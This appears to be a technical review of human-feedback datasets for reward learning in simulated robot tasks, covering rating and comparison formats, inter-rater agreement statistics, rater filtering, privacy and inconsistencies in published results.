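Suppose a clip of a collapse has a return of 1, and the thresholds are 2 between −1 and 0 and 4 between 0 and 1. The probability of a 0 is then 0.95 for an early rating and 0.22 for a later one. An early 0 on this clip has a loss of 0.05 if the program interprets it correctly, but 1.51 if the program treats it as a later 0. In the second case, training would raise the return of a clip that the rater had put in the worst class available. The description of the files mentions neither the order nor the time of the answers, so users may not be able to tell early 0s from later ones and correct for the difference.

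The length of a Hopper clip also partly indicates how well the robot did. Every Reacher clip is a complete episode of 50 steps, but Hopper clips last up to 200 steps and stop early if the robot falls. Kharyal and colleagues chose the 200-step limit because 50 steps were too few to judge a Hopper, while much longer clips make reward learning harder. A reward model that gives one point per step, whatever the robot does, will score a fall after 40 steps at 40 and a full clip at 200, so it separates falls from successes without having learned anything about hopping. A test of reward models on these ratings should include this model as a baseline.

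### What the R4 files contain

For each task, the release has a folder with three Python pickle files per rater. One contains the clips as states and actions, another contains the ratings, and the third contains each clip's undiscounted total hidden reward. These totals range from −45 to −3 on Reacher, averaging −13, and from 6 to 826 on Hopper, averaging 501. The release doesn't rescale or combine the ratings, so later users can choose their own model of the raters.

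The description includes no videos, so anyone who wants new raters to judge the same clips has to render them again from the stored states. Hopper's standard state omits the horizontal position, so if the files use that state, they also have to reconstruct the position by adding up the forward velocity over time.

The description also doesn't explain how a skipped clip appears in the files. Kharyal and colleagues refer to full sets of 159 and 115 ratings, so perhaps nobody skipped a clip, but users should check whether every clip has a label before matching the files by position.

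The rater codes may also not identify the same person across tasks. The published plots number participants from 1 to 7 for Reacher and from 1 to 6 for Hopper, but there were eight participants, so a number doesn't always refer to the same person. If the files use the same numbering, we can't test whether a rater who is strict on Reacher is also strict on Hopper.

The raters used an average of 6.22 classes on Reacher (standard deviation 2.30) and 6.57 on Hopper (standard deviation 2.26). These averages do not fit the number of raters, because seven whole numbers can average 6.14 or 6.29 but not 6.22, and six can average 6.50 or 6.67 but not 6.57. The figures would fit nine raters for Reacher (56 divided by 9) and seven for Hopper (46 divided by 7), but the study reports only eight participants in total. Anyone relying on either figure would first need to recount the raters and classes.

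Kharyal and colleagues warn against comparing raw ratings between raters. A 1 is the best rating on a scale of 0 and 1, but the second-worst on a scale from 0 to 9. Dividing each rating by the scale's maximum turns these into 1 and 0.11, but this assumes that both raters give their highest rating to equally good clips. R4 also needs each rater's classes renumbered from 0 upwards without gaps, because its loss compares them with ranks. If a rater used only −1, 0, 3 and 5, these become 0, 1, 2 and 3.

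All eight participants had a university degree. Seven worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. The ratings are useful for studying differences in scale and consistency, but they cannot show how people without a technical background would use such a scale.

### Uni-RLHF's five kinds of feedback

Uni-RLHF is a web platform that selects clips, shows them to raters, and converts their answers into a standard format. Yuan and colleagues define five kinds of feedback.

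| Feedback | What the rater does | Stored label |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Picks the better of two clips | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) for a tie |
| Attribute | Compares two clips on several qualities | One such pair of numbers for each quality |
| Evaluative | Rates one clip | A class number from 0 to n − 1 |
| Visual | Marks the important objects in an image | The corners of a box around each object |
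| Keypoint | Marks the decisive moments in a clip | A list of time steps |

The evaluative format follows White and colleagues' rating method. The printed formula for the class probabilities lacks the minus sign in the exponent, probably because of a misprint. Without the sign, the class containing the return would be the least likely, so anyone implementing the formula from the paper would need to restore it.

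The printed format for a comparison contains the two clips and the label, but no field for the rater. The instructions also allowed raters to choose "equal" when they could not decide, so a label of (0.5, 0.5) can mean either that the rater found the clips equally good or that the rater could not decide.

Attribute feedback could help with the fast but ugly gait, where a rater's choices do not show whether they misjudged the speed or disliked the movement. A rater who says the faster robot is slower has misjudged it, while one who says it is faster but less natural, and still prefers the other clip, dislikes the gait. Yuan and colleagues collected such labels for the DeepMind Walker, asking about speed, stride, leg preference, torso height and resemblance to a human. But the raters did not also say which clip they preferred overall, so the data cannot be used to tell the two explanations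 apart.

### What the crowd workers labelled

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 crowd workers, who were aged 18 to 45, came from many professions and had no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The published list contains 30 datasets. The Walker attribute set has 4,000 questions, and the other 29 have 2,000 each. The datasets contain 16.2 million steps, counting both clips in every pair, which is consistent with the paper's figure of more than 15 million. Playing every pair once, with its two clips side by side, would take 60 hours, or about 36 minutes per worker.

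The platform supports ratings, but the list contains no rating dataset, and the printed instructions cover only comparisons, attributes and keypoints. The much smaller R4 release is therefore more useful for studying human ratings in continuous control.

The list also doesn't fully match the experiments. Yuan and colleagues report scores for policies trained on crowd labels for three sets of expert robot-hand recordings, but the list has no labels for these recordings. It also leaves out the mazes where they tested keypoint feedback.

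Uni-RLHF can select pairs for raters to compare at random, by disagreement among several reward models, or by closeness to the current policy's behaviour. A dataset built from disagreements contains more pairs that are hard to judge than a random one, so error rates from the two are not comparable unless the records include the selection rule.

Yuan and colleagues tested some of these rules with 100 new labels per dataset. On a Hopper dataset, selecting by disagreement raised the policy's score from 43 to 63, averaged over three runs. On an ant maze, the reported gain was from 47 to 64. The maze result is doubtful because the score for random selection and its spread between runs are identical to those listed for a different learning algorithm in the main results. The score for a third selection rule also matches an entry from the main experiments.

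The platform can also collect labels online. Training continues while raters work through a queue, and the reward model updates when enough new answers have arrived. In a demonstration that used 200 labels to teach Walker to do front flips, the program queued 20 random pairs of clips every 10,000 steps and updated the reward model after every 50 labels. The policy may change before a rater answers, so an online record needs both the time when the program chose the clips and the time when the rater judged them.

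### Filtering crowd workers against experts

Yuan and colleagues tried to prevent labeling errors before training. They gave raters five worked examples with explanations, mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded labels when a rater's accuracy on those questions fell below a threshold. They also checked labels during collection and revised unclear instructions.

They tested these measures on a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Experts labelled 300 clips as a reference. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips in each of three settings: with the task description alone, with the examples added, and with both the examples and the filter. Agreement with the experts rose at each step and reached 98%.

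This result is hard to extend to other tasks. The driving instructions rank the criteria explicitly, starting with whether a car arrives, leaves the road or crashes, whereas "an unstable centre of gravity" in Hopper leaves much more room for judgement. The filter also raises agreement with experts by design, because it discards labels from people who disagree with them. Yuan and colleagues give neither the threshold nor the number of labels they discarded, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from selection rather than better labelling.

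Filtering raters with a few questions is also error-prone. Suppose each rater must correctly answer at least 16 of 20 expert-labelled questions. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes with probability 0.96, but one who is right only 70% of the time still passes with probability 0.24.

The same filter removes careful raters whose taste differs from the experts'. Suppose six of the 20 expert questions show a fast but ugly gait. A careful rater who prefers smoother movement and disagrees with the experts on only those six also gets 70% right, and always fails. Researchers who want everyone to apply the experts' criterion may accept this. For a study of disagreement, though, the discarded labels would be among the most interesting, so it would be better to keep them and mark them as rejected.

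### Small sets labelled by experts

Before the large crowdsourced collection, two papers on offline learning introduced much smaller sets of human comparisons. Kim and colleagues (2023) collected theirs for *Preference Transformer*, and An and colleagues (2023) collected theirs for DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. These sets contain 100 or 500 pairs of 100-step clips, labelled using written criteria. Later papers have reused them, and Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on sets of about this size.

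Small datasets are easy to check by hand, and a few experts following written criteria should label consistently. According to Yuan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that the human labels they collected often disagreed with labels from a program that used the hidden reward. The written criteria may explain this disagreement better than expert error does.

The small size of these sets limits what researchers can learn about raters from them. If 10 of 100 labels are wrong, the standard error of the estimated error rate is 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 16%. With 500 labels and the same error rate, the range narrows to between 7% and 13%. Researchers who reuse these sets also risk gradually tuning their methods to the same few hundred answers.

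### HumanTracker

Liu and colleagues wanted a measure of how well a robot copies human movement. The usual measures average the differences between the robot's pose and the human's, and miss faults that people notice at once, such as feet sliding along the ground. So the team collected comparisons and fitted a reward model to them with the Bradley–Terry loss. They used the resulting score to rate finished movements, not to train a policy, but the data have the same form as those for reward learning.

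The collection proceeded as follows.

1. Four existing controllers made the same simulated robot copy each recorded movement.
2. The program cut the results into windows of five seconds and selected windows at regular intervals from the full list.
3. For each selected window, it paired two of the four controllers. Each of the six possible pairings came up equally often.
4. A rater watched both versions at the same time, in random left-right order, and chose "left is better", "right is better", "similar" or "cannot compare".

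The six raters were doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics. They first checked whether either robot failed or lost its balance. If neither did, they compared jitter, foot sliding, consistency of locomotion and overall naturalness, in that order. The program recorded which controller appeared on which side, so it is possible to detect a rater who picks the left clip when unsure. The reward model was trained on 12,000 pairs.

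Each selected window produced only one comparison. If a single rater answered it, as the description suggests, the data contain no direct evidence of how often two specialists disagree about the same pair. Having a second specialist rate a few hundred of the pairs would have provided this evidence with little extra work.

Regular selection also gives most of the labels to common movements. The benchmark contains 153 hours of motion, of which 89 are everyday movements and only five are movements on the ground, such as kneeling and rolling. If the comparisons follow the same proportions, about 390 of 12,000 show ground movements. Ground movements are the hardest for the robots, and the best controller completes only 33% of them. Raters probably also chose "cannot compare" more often for these movements, which would leave even fewer labels.

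### Separating ties from failures to compare

Liu and colleagues treat pairs labeled "similar" as ties in training and leave out pairs labeled "cannot compare". If a dataset used one label for both, later users would have to treat all of these pairs as ties or leave them all out, which is worse than handling the two kinds separately.

Suppose raters judge 100 clip pairs of the same type. They prefer A in 40 pairs and B in 20, call 20 similar, and cannot compare the other 20. The table shows the difference in return that a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 would fit, counting each tie as half a vote for each clip.

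| Treatment | Share for A | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ties and drop "cannot compare" | 50 of 80 | 0.51 |
| Count both as ties | 60 of 100 | 0.41 |
| Drop both | 40 of 60 | 0.69 |

Even the label "cannot compare" combines two cases. Raters were to use it when both robots were unusable and also when they could not see enough to decide. The first case is an absolute judgement, much like rating both clips "bad", and a reward model could learn from it. The second gives no information about the robots. If each case had its own button, the raters would have provided more information with almost no extra effort.

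### Keeping clips from the same movement together

To test a reward model, researchers hold back some of the labels during training. The test only works if the held-back clips are new to the model. Two consecutive windows of the same movement can be almost identical, so a model trained on one may predict the label of the other without having learned a general rule, a problem researchers call leakage.

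Liu and colleagues avoid overlap between the training and held-back sets by keeping all clips from one original movement on the same side of an 80/20 split. They also take the comparisons only from movements in the benchmark's training portion. A random split would not have prevented the overlap, because if five comparisons came from the same movement, a held-back comparison would have at least one of the other four in the training set 99.8% of the time.

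The same problem can affect data from simpler robots. Each of Yuan and colleagues' running and hopping datasets has 4,000 clips totaling 800,000 steps, so many clips will overlap unless the source recording is much longer. Users can keep overlapping clips together only if the record shows where each clip begins and which episode it comes from.

### What later users cannot recover

Merging raw labels can be left until later, since it can't be undone. If nine raters compare the same two clips, a dataset that stores only the majority answer records a nine-to-zero vote and a five-to-four vote identically. Storing the vote counts without identifying the raters preserves the uncertainty, but users can't tell whether the same four people are in the minority whenever the vote is five to four.

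Leaving out skipped questions makes raters look more accurate than they would be if they answered every question. Suppose 70 of 100 pairs are easy and raters get 95% of them right, while the other 30 are hard and they get 60% right. If they answer everything, 15.5% of the labels are wrong. If they skip all the hard pairs, only 5% are wrong, but the data contain no hard pairs. A simulated rater with a 5% error rate on every pair would then imitate these people poorly. A record of skipped pairs is useful even without labels, because it shows which movements people find difficult to judge.

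### Privacy and consent

Some information that would help researchers could also identify the raters. For example, linking the ratings from Kharyal and colleagues to each rater's expertise could show whether reinforcement learning experts judge Hopper differently from other people. The paper gives age, education, gender, ethnicity and expertise only as totals, and the listed files do not link them to individual ratings. This is a sensible precaution in a group of eight. Only one participant was between 60 and 70, so anyone who knew that person had taken part could find their ratings if the files included ages.

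Ratings of a hopping robot can show how carefully a person worked, though they reveal little about that person's private life. A crowd worker may not want a future employer to see their error rate, and colleagues might recognise one of six doctoral researchers even if a code replaces the name. Describing raters by broad group reduces this risk. For example, the R4 files could record whether a rater works in reinforcement learning, which would divide the participants into groups of three and five. Recording the time since the start of a session is safer than recording the date and hour, and is just as useful for detecting fatigue.

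The clips in Liu and colleagues' benchmark contain data about people, unlike clips of a simulated Hopper. The source movements come from 24 professional performers, and the release includes a body model fitted to each recorded movement.

Researchers have to settle these questions before they collect any labels, because consent to take part in a study does not automatically cover publication of individual answers. If a rater withdraws, keeping a separate file for each rater makes it easy to remove their data from the original release, but this does not change copies that others have already downloaded or reward models trained on those copies.

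## How raters are compared

Once a dataset records who gave each label, researchers can compare the raters. They may be asking any of four questions, which are easy to confuse:

- Do two raters give the same labels to the same clips? (agreement)
- Does one rater give the same label on a second viewing? (repeatability)
- Do the labels match an expert's labels or the hidden reward? (accuracy)
- Does a policy trained on the labels move well? (usefulness)

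A rater can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Someone who dislikes a fast but ugly gait may give the same answers when asked again, but those answers may conflict with the hidden reward and with the answers of colleagues who want speed. A policy trained on this rater's labels may move exactly as the rater wishes and still score poorly on the hidden reward. Raters can also agree with one another because they all misjudge the speed of a flailing robot in the same way.

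Measuring both repeatability and agreement helps to explain why raters differ. Suppose slips make a rater wrong on a random 10% of pairs. The rater then gives the same answer twice on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. Two raters with this error rate and the same criterion also agree on 82%. If each rater repeats 82% of their answers but the two agree on only 64%, slips cannot explain the gap, so the raters must differ in what they want or in how they misjudge the clips.

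A repeat test needs care because a rater may remember the first answer. Researchers should also swap the positions of the two clips, so that a rater who always picks the left one contradicts every earlier answer instead of repeating it.

The trust values that some methods infer during training reflect how well a rater's labels fit a reward model trained on the whole group's labels. They therefore cannot replace these measurements, because they do not separate a rater's accuracy from agreement with the group.

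### Allowing for chance

Percentage agreement is the share of clips or pairs that two raters label identically. It can be high even if the raters are careless. Suppose two raters each call 90% of an early policy's clips bad and the rest good. If they assigned these labels at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the clips.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

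Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals chance. If two raters agree on 90% of the clips and chance agreement is 82%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. If each rater called half the clips bad, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from an early and a late policy are therefore hard to compare, even if the raters were equally careful.

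Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, so confusing "bad" with "good" counts no more than confusing "bad" with "neutral". Weighted kappa takes the distance between classes into account. With the common quadratic weights, it is

κ_w = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

A disagreement of two classes then counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. This assumes that the classes are evenly spaced, but "bad", "neutral" and "good" may not be.

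Both kappas compare two raters who labelled the same clips. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing labels:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same clip. Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset, whoever gave them. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. It is 0 for matching labels and 1 for different ones when classes are unordered, and the squared difference when labels are numerical scores. For ordered classes, it depends on how many labels in the dataset lie between the two. Clips with only one label contribute nothing to alpha.

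### The same order in different numbers

Suppose two raters score the same five Hopper clips. One gives them 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3, and the other gives them 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. They disagree on every clip's score but never contradict each other about which of two clips is better.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.04 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.21 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | −0.09 |
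| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.97 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.95 |

Kappa and alpha are low here because they treat a number as meaning the same thing for every rater, while a 2 is the first rater's second-best score and the second rater's worst. The ordinal version of alpha doesn't help, because it places both raters' numbers on one scale before measuring how far apart they are.

Rank correlations use only the order within each rater's own scores. Spearman's replaces the scores with ranks and computes an ordinary correlation. Kendall's tau-b counts pairs of clips:

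τ_b = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂))

N is the number of pairs, C the number both raters put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs that the first and second raters tie. Five clips form ten pairs. The first rater ties one pair, and the raters order the other nine alike, so tau-b is 9 / √(9 × 10) = 0.95.

The tie keeps tau-b below 1 even though the raters never contradict each other. This matters when raters choose their own scales, as in the R4 study, where Kharyal and colleagues report that raters used between 4 and 12 classes. If one rater spreads a large set of clips evenly over 4 classes and another spreads them evenly over 12, their tau-b cannot exceed about 0.90. Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, (C − D) / (C + D), leaves out tied pairs and equals 1 in the example. But gamma can also equal 1 for a rater who ties nearly everything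 and orders only a few obvious pairs.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure how strict raters are. Two raters can correlate perfectly even if one calls a clip a failure and the other calls it acceptable. This is harmless when the labels are only used to rank movements, but it matters if someone wants to know whether a robot is good enough to use.

### Putting ratings on one scale

Before pooling ratings, researchers can standardise each rater's scores to a common scale by subtracting the rater's mean and dividing by the rater's standard deviation. In the example, the best clip's scores of 3 and 9 become 1.57 and 1.49, and Krippendorff's alpha for the numerical scores rises from −0.09 to 0.99.

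This conversion assumes that the raters' scales differ only in starting point and step size, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, and that the raters saw clips of similar quality. Percentile ranking replaces each score with its position among the rater's own scores, so it drops the first assumption but still needs the second.

Suppose two raters use exactly the same scale, but one sees clips from an early policy and scores them 0, 1 and 2, while the other sees clips from a trained policy and scores them 6, 7 and 8. Standardising each rater's scores turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The best of the poor clips now ranks above the worst of the good ones, although the raw scores had them in the right order. Percentile ranking causes the same error.

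Assigning clips at random prevents this on average, but small samples still differ in average quality. With 20 random clips per rater, the standard error of a rater's mean clip quality is 0.22 standard deviations, and with 100 clips it is 0.10. A safer approach is to give everyone some of the same clips, calculate the mean and standard deviation of each rater's ratings from those clips alone, and apply them to the rater's other ratings.

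Standardising can also magnify mistakes. If a rater gives 99 clips a 3 and accidentally gives one clip a 4, the 4 becomes a score almost 10 standard deviations above that rater's mean, which outweighs everyone else's considered judgements.

### Why raters need shared clips

Agreement between raters can be measured directly only if they label some of the same clips. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *AlignDiff*, where they collected labels for controllers whose speed, height and style a user can adjust. They paid 100 crowd workers to give 120 labels each, for a total of 4,000 for each of three simulated robots. Each pair of videos lasted about three seconds. The workers chose the left clip, the right clip or "equal" separately for each quality.

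No two workers had labelled the same pairs, so Dong and colleagues contacted some of them again, and three agreed to label the same 100 randomly chosen pairs of Walker clips. They counted an agreement only when all three gave the same answer. For speed and torso height, they also compared the original crowd labels with values measured by the simulator. The table shows both results as percentages, with and without "equal" answers.

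| Quality | Three raters, all answers | Three raters, without "equal" | Crowd and simulator, all answers | Crowd and simulator, without "equal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 84 | 99 | 85.6 | 97.0 |
| Torso height | 77 | 91 | 84.3 | 98.2 |
| Stride length | 81 | 93 | – | – |
| Leg preference | 79 | 97 | – | – |
| Resemblance to a human | 72 | 86 | – | – |

Much of the disagreement was about whether a difference was large enough to mention. Without the "equal" answers, the raters almost always agree on which robot is faster. The simulator rarely measures two exactly equal speeds, so an "equal" answer may count as an error even if it was sensible. If every "equal" answer counted as an error, about 12% of the crowd's speed labels must have been "equal".

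Raters agreed least on resemblance to a human, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the quality being abstract and raters having different standards. The instructions told raters to mark down falling, shaking and unsteady standing, but left them to decide which of two steady gaits looked more human.

Even so, 86% unanimity among three raters corresponds to about 91% agreement between two. When three people choose between two clips and are not unanimous, two agree and the third differs, so two of the three pairs of raters disagree. If left and right answers were equally common, kappa would be about 0.81. Comparing the 86% with a two-person figure from another study would understate how often these raters agreed.

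With only 100 pairs, the standard error of each figure is about four percentage points, so the gap between 72% for resemblance and 77% for torso height could be due to chance. The three raters also volunteered to return, and may have been more careful than the rest. If three raters each judged speed correctly 97% of the time and made independent errors, they would all agree on 91% of pairs, but these three agreed on 99%. On torso height, they agreed less often than expected, on 91% of pairs rather than 95%.

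If every worker in the original collection had received the same ten pairs among their 120, only about 8% of the labels would have gone to measuring agreement across the whole crowd. A few unannounced repeats in each queue would also have shown whether each worker gave the same answer twice.

### Indirect evidence of agreement

When raters have no clips in common, a researcher can test whether a model trained on some of the labels predicts the others. Purely random labels would limit the model's accuracy to about 50%. Dong and colleagues held back 800 of the 4,000 Walker labels and trained on some or all of the other 3,200.

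| Quality | Accuracy with 800 training labels | Accuracy with 3,200 training labels |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 91.8% | 92.5% |
| Torso height | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Stride length | 82.8% | 83.0% |
| Leg preference | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| Resemblance to a human | 79.3% | 87.6% |

Only the accuracy for human resemblance rose clearly with more labels. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that raters apply varying standards to it. But a complicated standard that the raters shared would have the same effect, because a model would also need more examples to learn it. With 3,200 labels, the model predicted human resemblance better than stride length or leg preference, although the three raters had agreed less about it. Predictability therefore depends on both how consistently people judge a quality and how easily a model can recognise it. The accuracy figures are slightly optimistic because each is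 the best result on the held-back labels at any point in training.

Dong and colleagues also compared groups of people in a separate evaluation, in which 424 people sorted videos by the strength of a quality. Average accuracy did not differ significantly between men and women (p = 0.82) or between people with and without AI experience (p = 0.89). The researchers conclude that the evaluation is reliable. But two groups can have the same average accuracy and make mistakes on different videos, so equal averages do not show that the groups agree. A high p-value also does not prove that the averages are equal.

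### Five raters and a pair of robot hands

In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked five people to judge simulated robot hands on tasks such as catching a ball or unscrewing a bottle cap. The raters watched two attempts at the same task and chose the one that looked more human, or answered "not sure".

Ding and colleagues score each policy by subtracting its losses from its wins and dividing by the number of decided comparisons. A policy with six wins and two losses scores 0.5. They show each rater's scores separately for two tasks, one with a switch and one in which two hands throw balls to each other. Most raters' scores are in the same direction as the overall score, but some are in the opposite direction.

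This breakdown cannot show how much the raters disagreed, because each saw a different random sample of pairs. One rater may have seen a policy's best attempts and another its worst. The samples may also have been very small. A regular round of labelling had 1,000 comparisons across up to 20 tasks. If the scores came from such a round and the five raters shared the work evenly, each rater judged about ten pairs per task. With ten policies per task, each rater saw each policy only about twice, so a single odd clip could reverse its score.

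Per-policy scores also hide disagreement about individual clips. A score near zero can mean that a policy is average, or that it makes some very natural movements and some very strange ones.

When the same five people later evaluated the trained policies, they answered "not sure" in between 51% and 62% of trials. Ding and colleagues had told them to state a preference only if they saw a clear difference. An agreement figure that excludes these answers would cover fewer than half of the pairs, and mostly the easy ones. Instructions that encourage caution can therefore raise measured agreement without improving the raters' judgment.

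### Labels that contradict the hidden reward

Checking labels against a reference is the most convenient test because it needs no second rater. The crowd-labelling platform Uni-RLHF uses questions that experts have answered, and researchers can use the hidden reward wherever a task has one. However, a mismatch is hard to interpret. In the R4 study, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar hidden returns. Kharyal and colleagues take this as a sign that human ratings capture preferences that the hidden reward lacks, but careless rating would produce the same pattern.

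Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, interpret a more extreme mismatch in the opposite way, concluding that the human labels are exceptionally noisy. They examined human comparisons for two sets of recordings from Adroit Pen, in which a simulated hand turns a pen to a target position. The labels contradicted the hidden reward in 60% of comparisons in the pen-human set and 55% in the pen-cloned set.

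Random noise alone does not explain a 60% contradiction rate. A rater who labels at random contradicts the hidden reward half the time, and one who tries to follow it but sometimes makes mistakes does so less often. The analysis does not give the number of labels, which determines how many standard errors 60% is above chance. It would be two with 100 labels and more than four with 500. The 55% figure would be one standard error above chance with 100 labels and about two with 500.

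Ties could account for the excess, but Yang and colleagues don't explain how they counted them. If the raters called a third of the pairs equal and agreed with the hidden reward on 60% of the rest, counting each tie as a contradiction would give 33% + 0.4 × 67% = 60% contradictions. The raters would still have agreed with the hidden reward more often than not when they expressed a preference.

Raters who judge by a different criterion from the hidden reward can contradict it in any proportion of comparisons. For example, one clip might show the pen already in position at the start, and another might show the hand skilfully turning it there. If the hidden reward is given for every step that the pen is in position, the first clip scores higher, but a rater who wants to see the pen turned will always prefer the second. The labels for these tasks came from the *Preference Transformer* project,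 whose raters followed written criteria, so it is plausible that they consistently departed from the hidden reward.

Yang and colleagues support their reading with an experiment on Quadruped, where they flipped a growing share of simulated labels. As the share approached 50%, every method they tested got worse and their own lost much of its advantage. This is expected, since a comparison with a 50% chance of being flipped carries no information. The experiment shows that random errors hurt performance on Quadruped, but not that the Pen labels contain such errors.

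The policies trained on the Pen labels did not collapse in the same way. The table shows their scores, averaged over five runs for Yang and colleagues' method. DPPO trains a policy without a reward model, and LiRE learns from ranked lists of clips.

| Recordings | Labels contradicting the hidden reward | DPPO | LiRE | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pen-human | 60% | 76.3 | 4.5 | 70.2 |
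| pen-cloned | 55% | 75.1 | 14.4 | 89.0 |

Two of the three methods scored at least 70, but this seems to be only weak evidence that the labels have value, because offline training can produce a good policy from poor labels if the recordings already show good behaviour. Yang and colleagues' settings for Pen also include a term for imitating the recorded actions. The scores would be stronger evidence if the same methods did much worse with randomly shuffled labels. LiRE's low scores do not show that the labels are worthless, since Yang and colleagues attribute them to its reliance on repeated clips.

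Another possible cause is that the labels are matched to the wrong clips. This happens if a researcher loads a different version of the recordings, and about half of the labels will then contradict the hidden reward even if the raters made no mistakes.

Collecting more labels could help distinguish these explanations. If the original raters were guessing, a second rater would match their answers about half the time. If they were following a shared criterion, a second rater with the same instructions would match them much more often, even if that criterion differed from the hidden reward. Having the original raters label the same clips again would also detect a private criterion that a rater applied consistently. Match rates near 50% in both tests would point to guessing or misplaced labels, and comparing the stored clips with the original videos would show which. Without these tests, the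 60% and 55% figures measure departure from the hidden reward. Calling them noise rates assumes that the raters were trying to follow that reward.

### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Researchers can compare reward functions instead of labels. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), measures how similarly two reward functions, such as a learned one and the hidden one, rank a set of trajectories (recordings of the robot's behaviour).

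Kendall's formula can be applied to returns instead of ratings. Suppose the hidden reward gives three clips returns of 10, 12 and 20, and a learned reward gives the same clips 4, 3 and 9. The two functions disagree on the order of the first two clips and agree on the other two pairs, so the correlation is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Doubling all the learned returns or adding a constant to them does not change the correlation. It therefore suits reward models fitted to comparisons, because the labels do not determine the scale or the constant.

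The same calculation works with a person's ratings in place of one of the reward functions. A researcher could compute one correlation per rater to see whose judgements the reward model matches most closely. A model fitted to pooled labels might match the majority's ratings well and a minority's hardly at all, and a single average would not show the difference.

Kharyal and colleagues applied the coefficient only to rewards learned from simulated labels. They report that R4's rewards were generally closer to the hidden reward than those of competing methods.

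A reward function with a higher coefficient does not necessarily produce a better policy. A rank correlation like Kendall's gives every pair of trajectories the same weight. Putting two falls in the wrong order lowers the coefficient as much as putting a good run above an excellent one, although a trained policy may never fall. The policy may also make movements that don't appear in any of the trajectories. A high coefficient is therefore evidence that a reward function is accurate on those trajectories, but researchers still have to train a policy to find out how useful the reward function is.

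## Results with human raters and with simulated ones

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulated raters. Muslimani and Taylor reviewed 45 studies of learning from comparisons, published between 2012 and 2024, to see how often researchers also test their algorithms with people. They report that fewer than half of the studies used raters other than the study's own authors.

Their list has 22 studies with outside raters and 23 without, but one paper, by Metcalf and colleagues (2023), appears in both groups. Unless one of those entries was meant to be a different paper, the list contains only 44 studies. The share with outside raters is then exactly half if the Metcalf paper used them and 48% if it did not, so "about half" is safer than "fewer than half". Given this inconsistency, any single entry, such as the "no" for RIME, is worth checking against the paper before anyone relies on it.

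Muslimani and Taylor found the papers through Google searches and citations of well-known works, including the 2017 method and PEBBLE. They left out papers that existed only as preprints, work on language models and purely theoretical work. The list includes the benchmark B-Pref, so not every paper on it proposes an algorithm.

The 22 studies with outside raters also differ greatly in size. Four do not give the number of participants, and the other 18 had between 4 and 143, with a median of 19. Only nine of the 22 (41%) included non-experts, and according to Muslimani and Taylor, none described its participants well enough to show whom the results apply to.

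### Sixteen people and a balancing pole

Muslimani and Taylor tested their method with 16 people. The method first trains the reward model on poor movements. Seven participants compared clips of a pendulum that has to swing up and balance, and twelve compared clips of a pole on a moving cart, so three did both. Each participant trained one policy with PEBBLE and one with the new method. The limit was 40 comparisons for the pendulum and 48 for the cart.

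On both tasks, the new method significantly beat PEBBLE in either the final return or the area under the learning curve. On the cart task, it did about as well with people as with a simulated rater. But the researchers had chosen these tasks because a few comparisons are enough to solve them. Anyone can also see whether a pole is upright, so people and programs can agree much more easily here than on the quality of a gait. Muslimani and Taylor cite a 50-participant study by Metcalf and colleagues (2024) that found discrepancies between results with simulated and human feedback.

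They also conclude that their method works regardless of a person's background, because they found no significant differences between groups. On the cart task, however, participants with only a high-school diploma had an average area under the curve of 6,248, compared with 11,045 for those with a degree. The diploma group had at most three participants, so the test could easily miss a real difference of this size. The p-value of 0.794 for this difference is also misleading, because the tests seem to be one-sided. Two tables show the same averages for two groups of pendulum participants, but their p-values are 0.258 and 0.742, which add up to 1. A two-sided test on the cart task would give about 0.41.

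### Ratings and comparisons in equal time

A comparison takes more effort than a rating because the rater has to watch two clips rather than one, so White and colleagues gave both kinds of feedback the same amount of time. They recruited 20 people who did not know the tasks. Seven taught Cheetah to run, seven taught a simulated swimmer to move forward, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes giving ratings and 30 minutes giving comparisons, in random order and with a ten-minute break. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and there were only two rating classes. The policy trained while the person gave feedback, then continued training without human feedback up to four million steps.

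On average, participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, or about 421 ratings or 261 comparisons in half an hour. They saw more clips when comparing, about 522 against 421. Each comparison involved two clips but took only 61% longer than a rating, so matching the number of clips would not equalise the effort either. The ratio depends on the task, and on Cheetah a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar.

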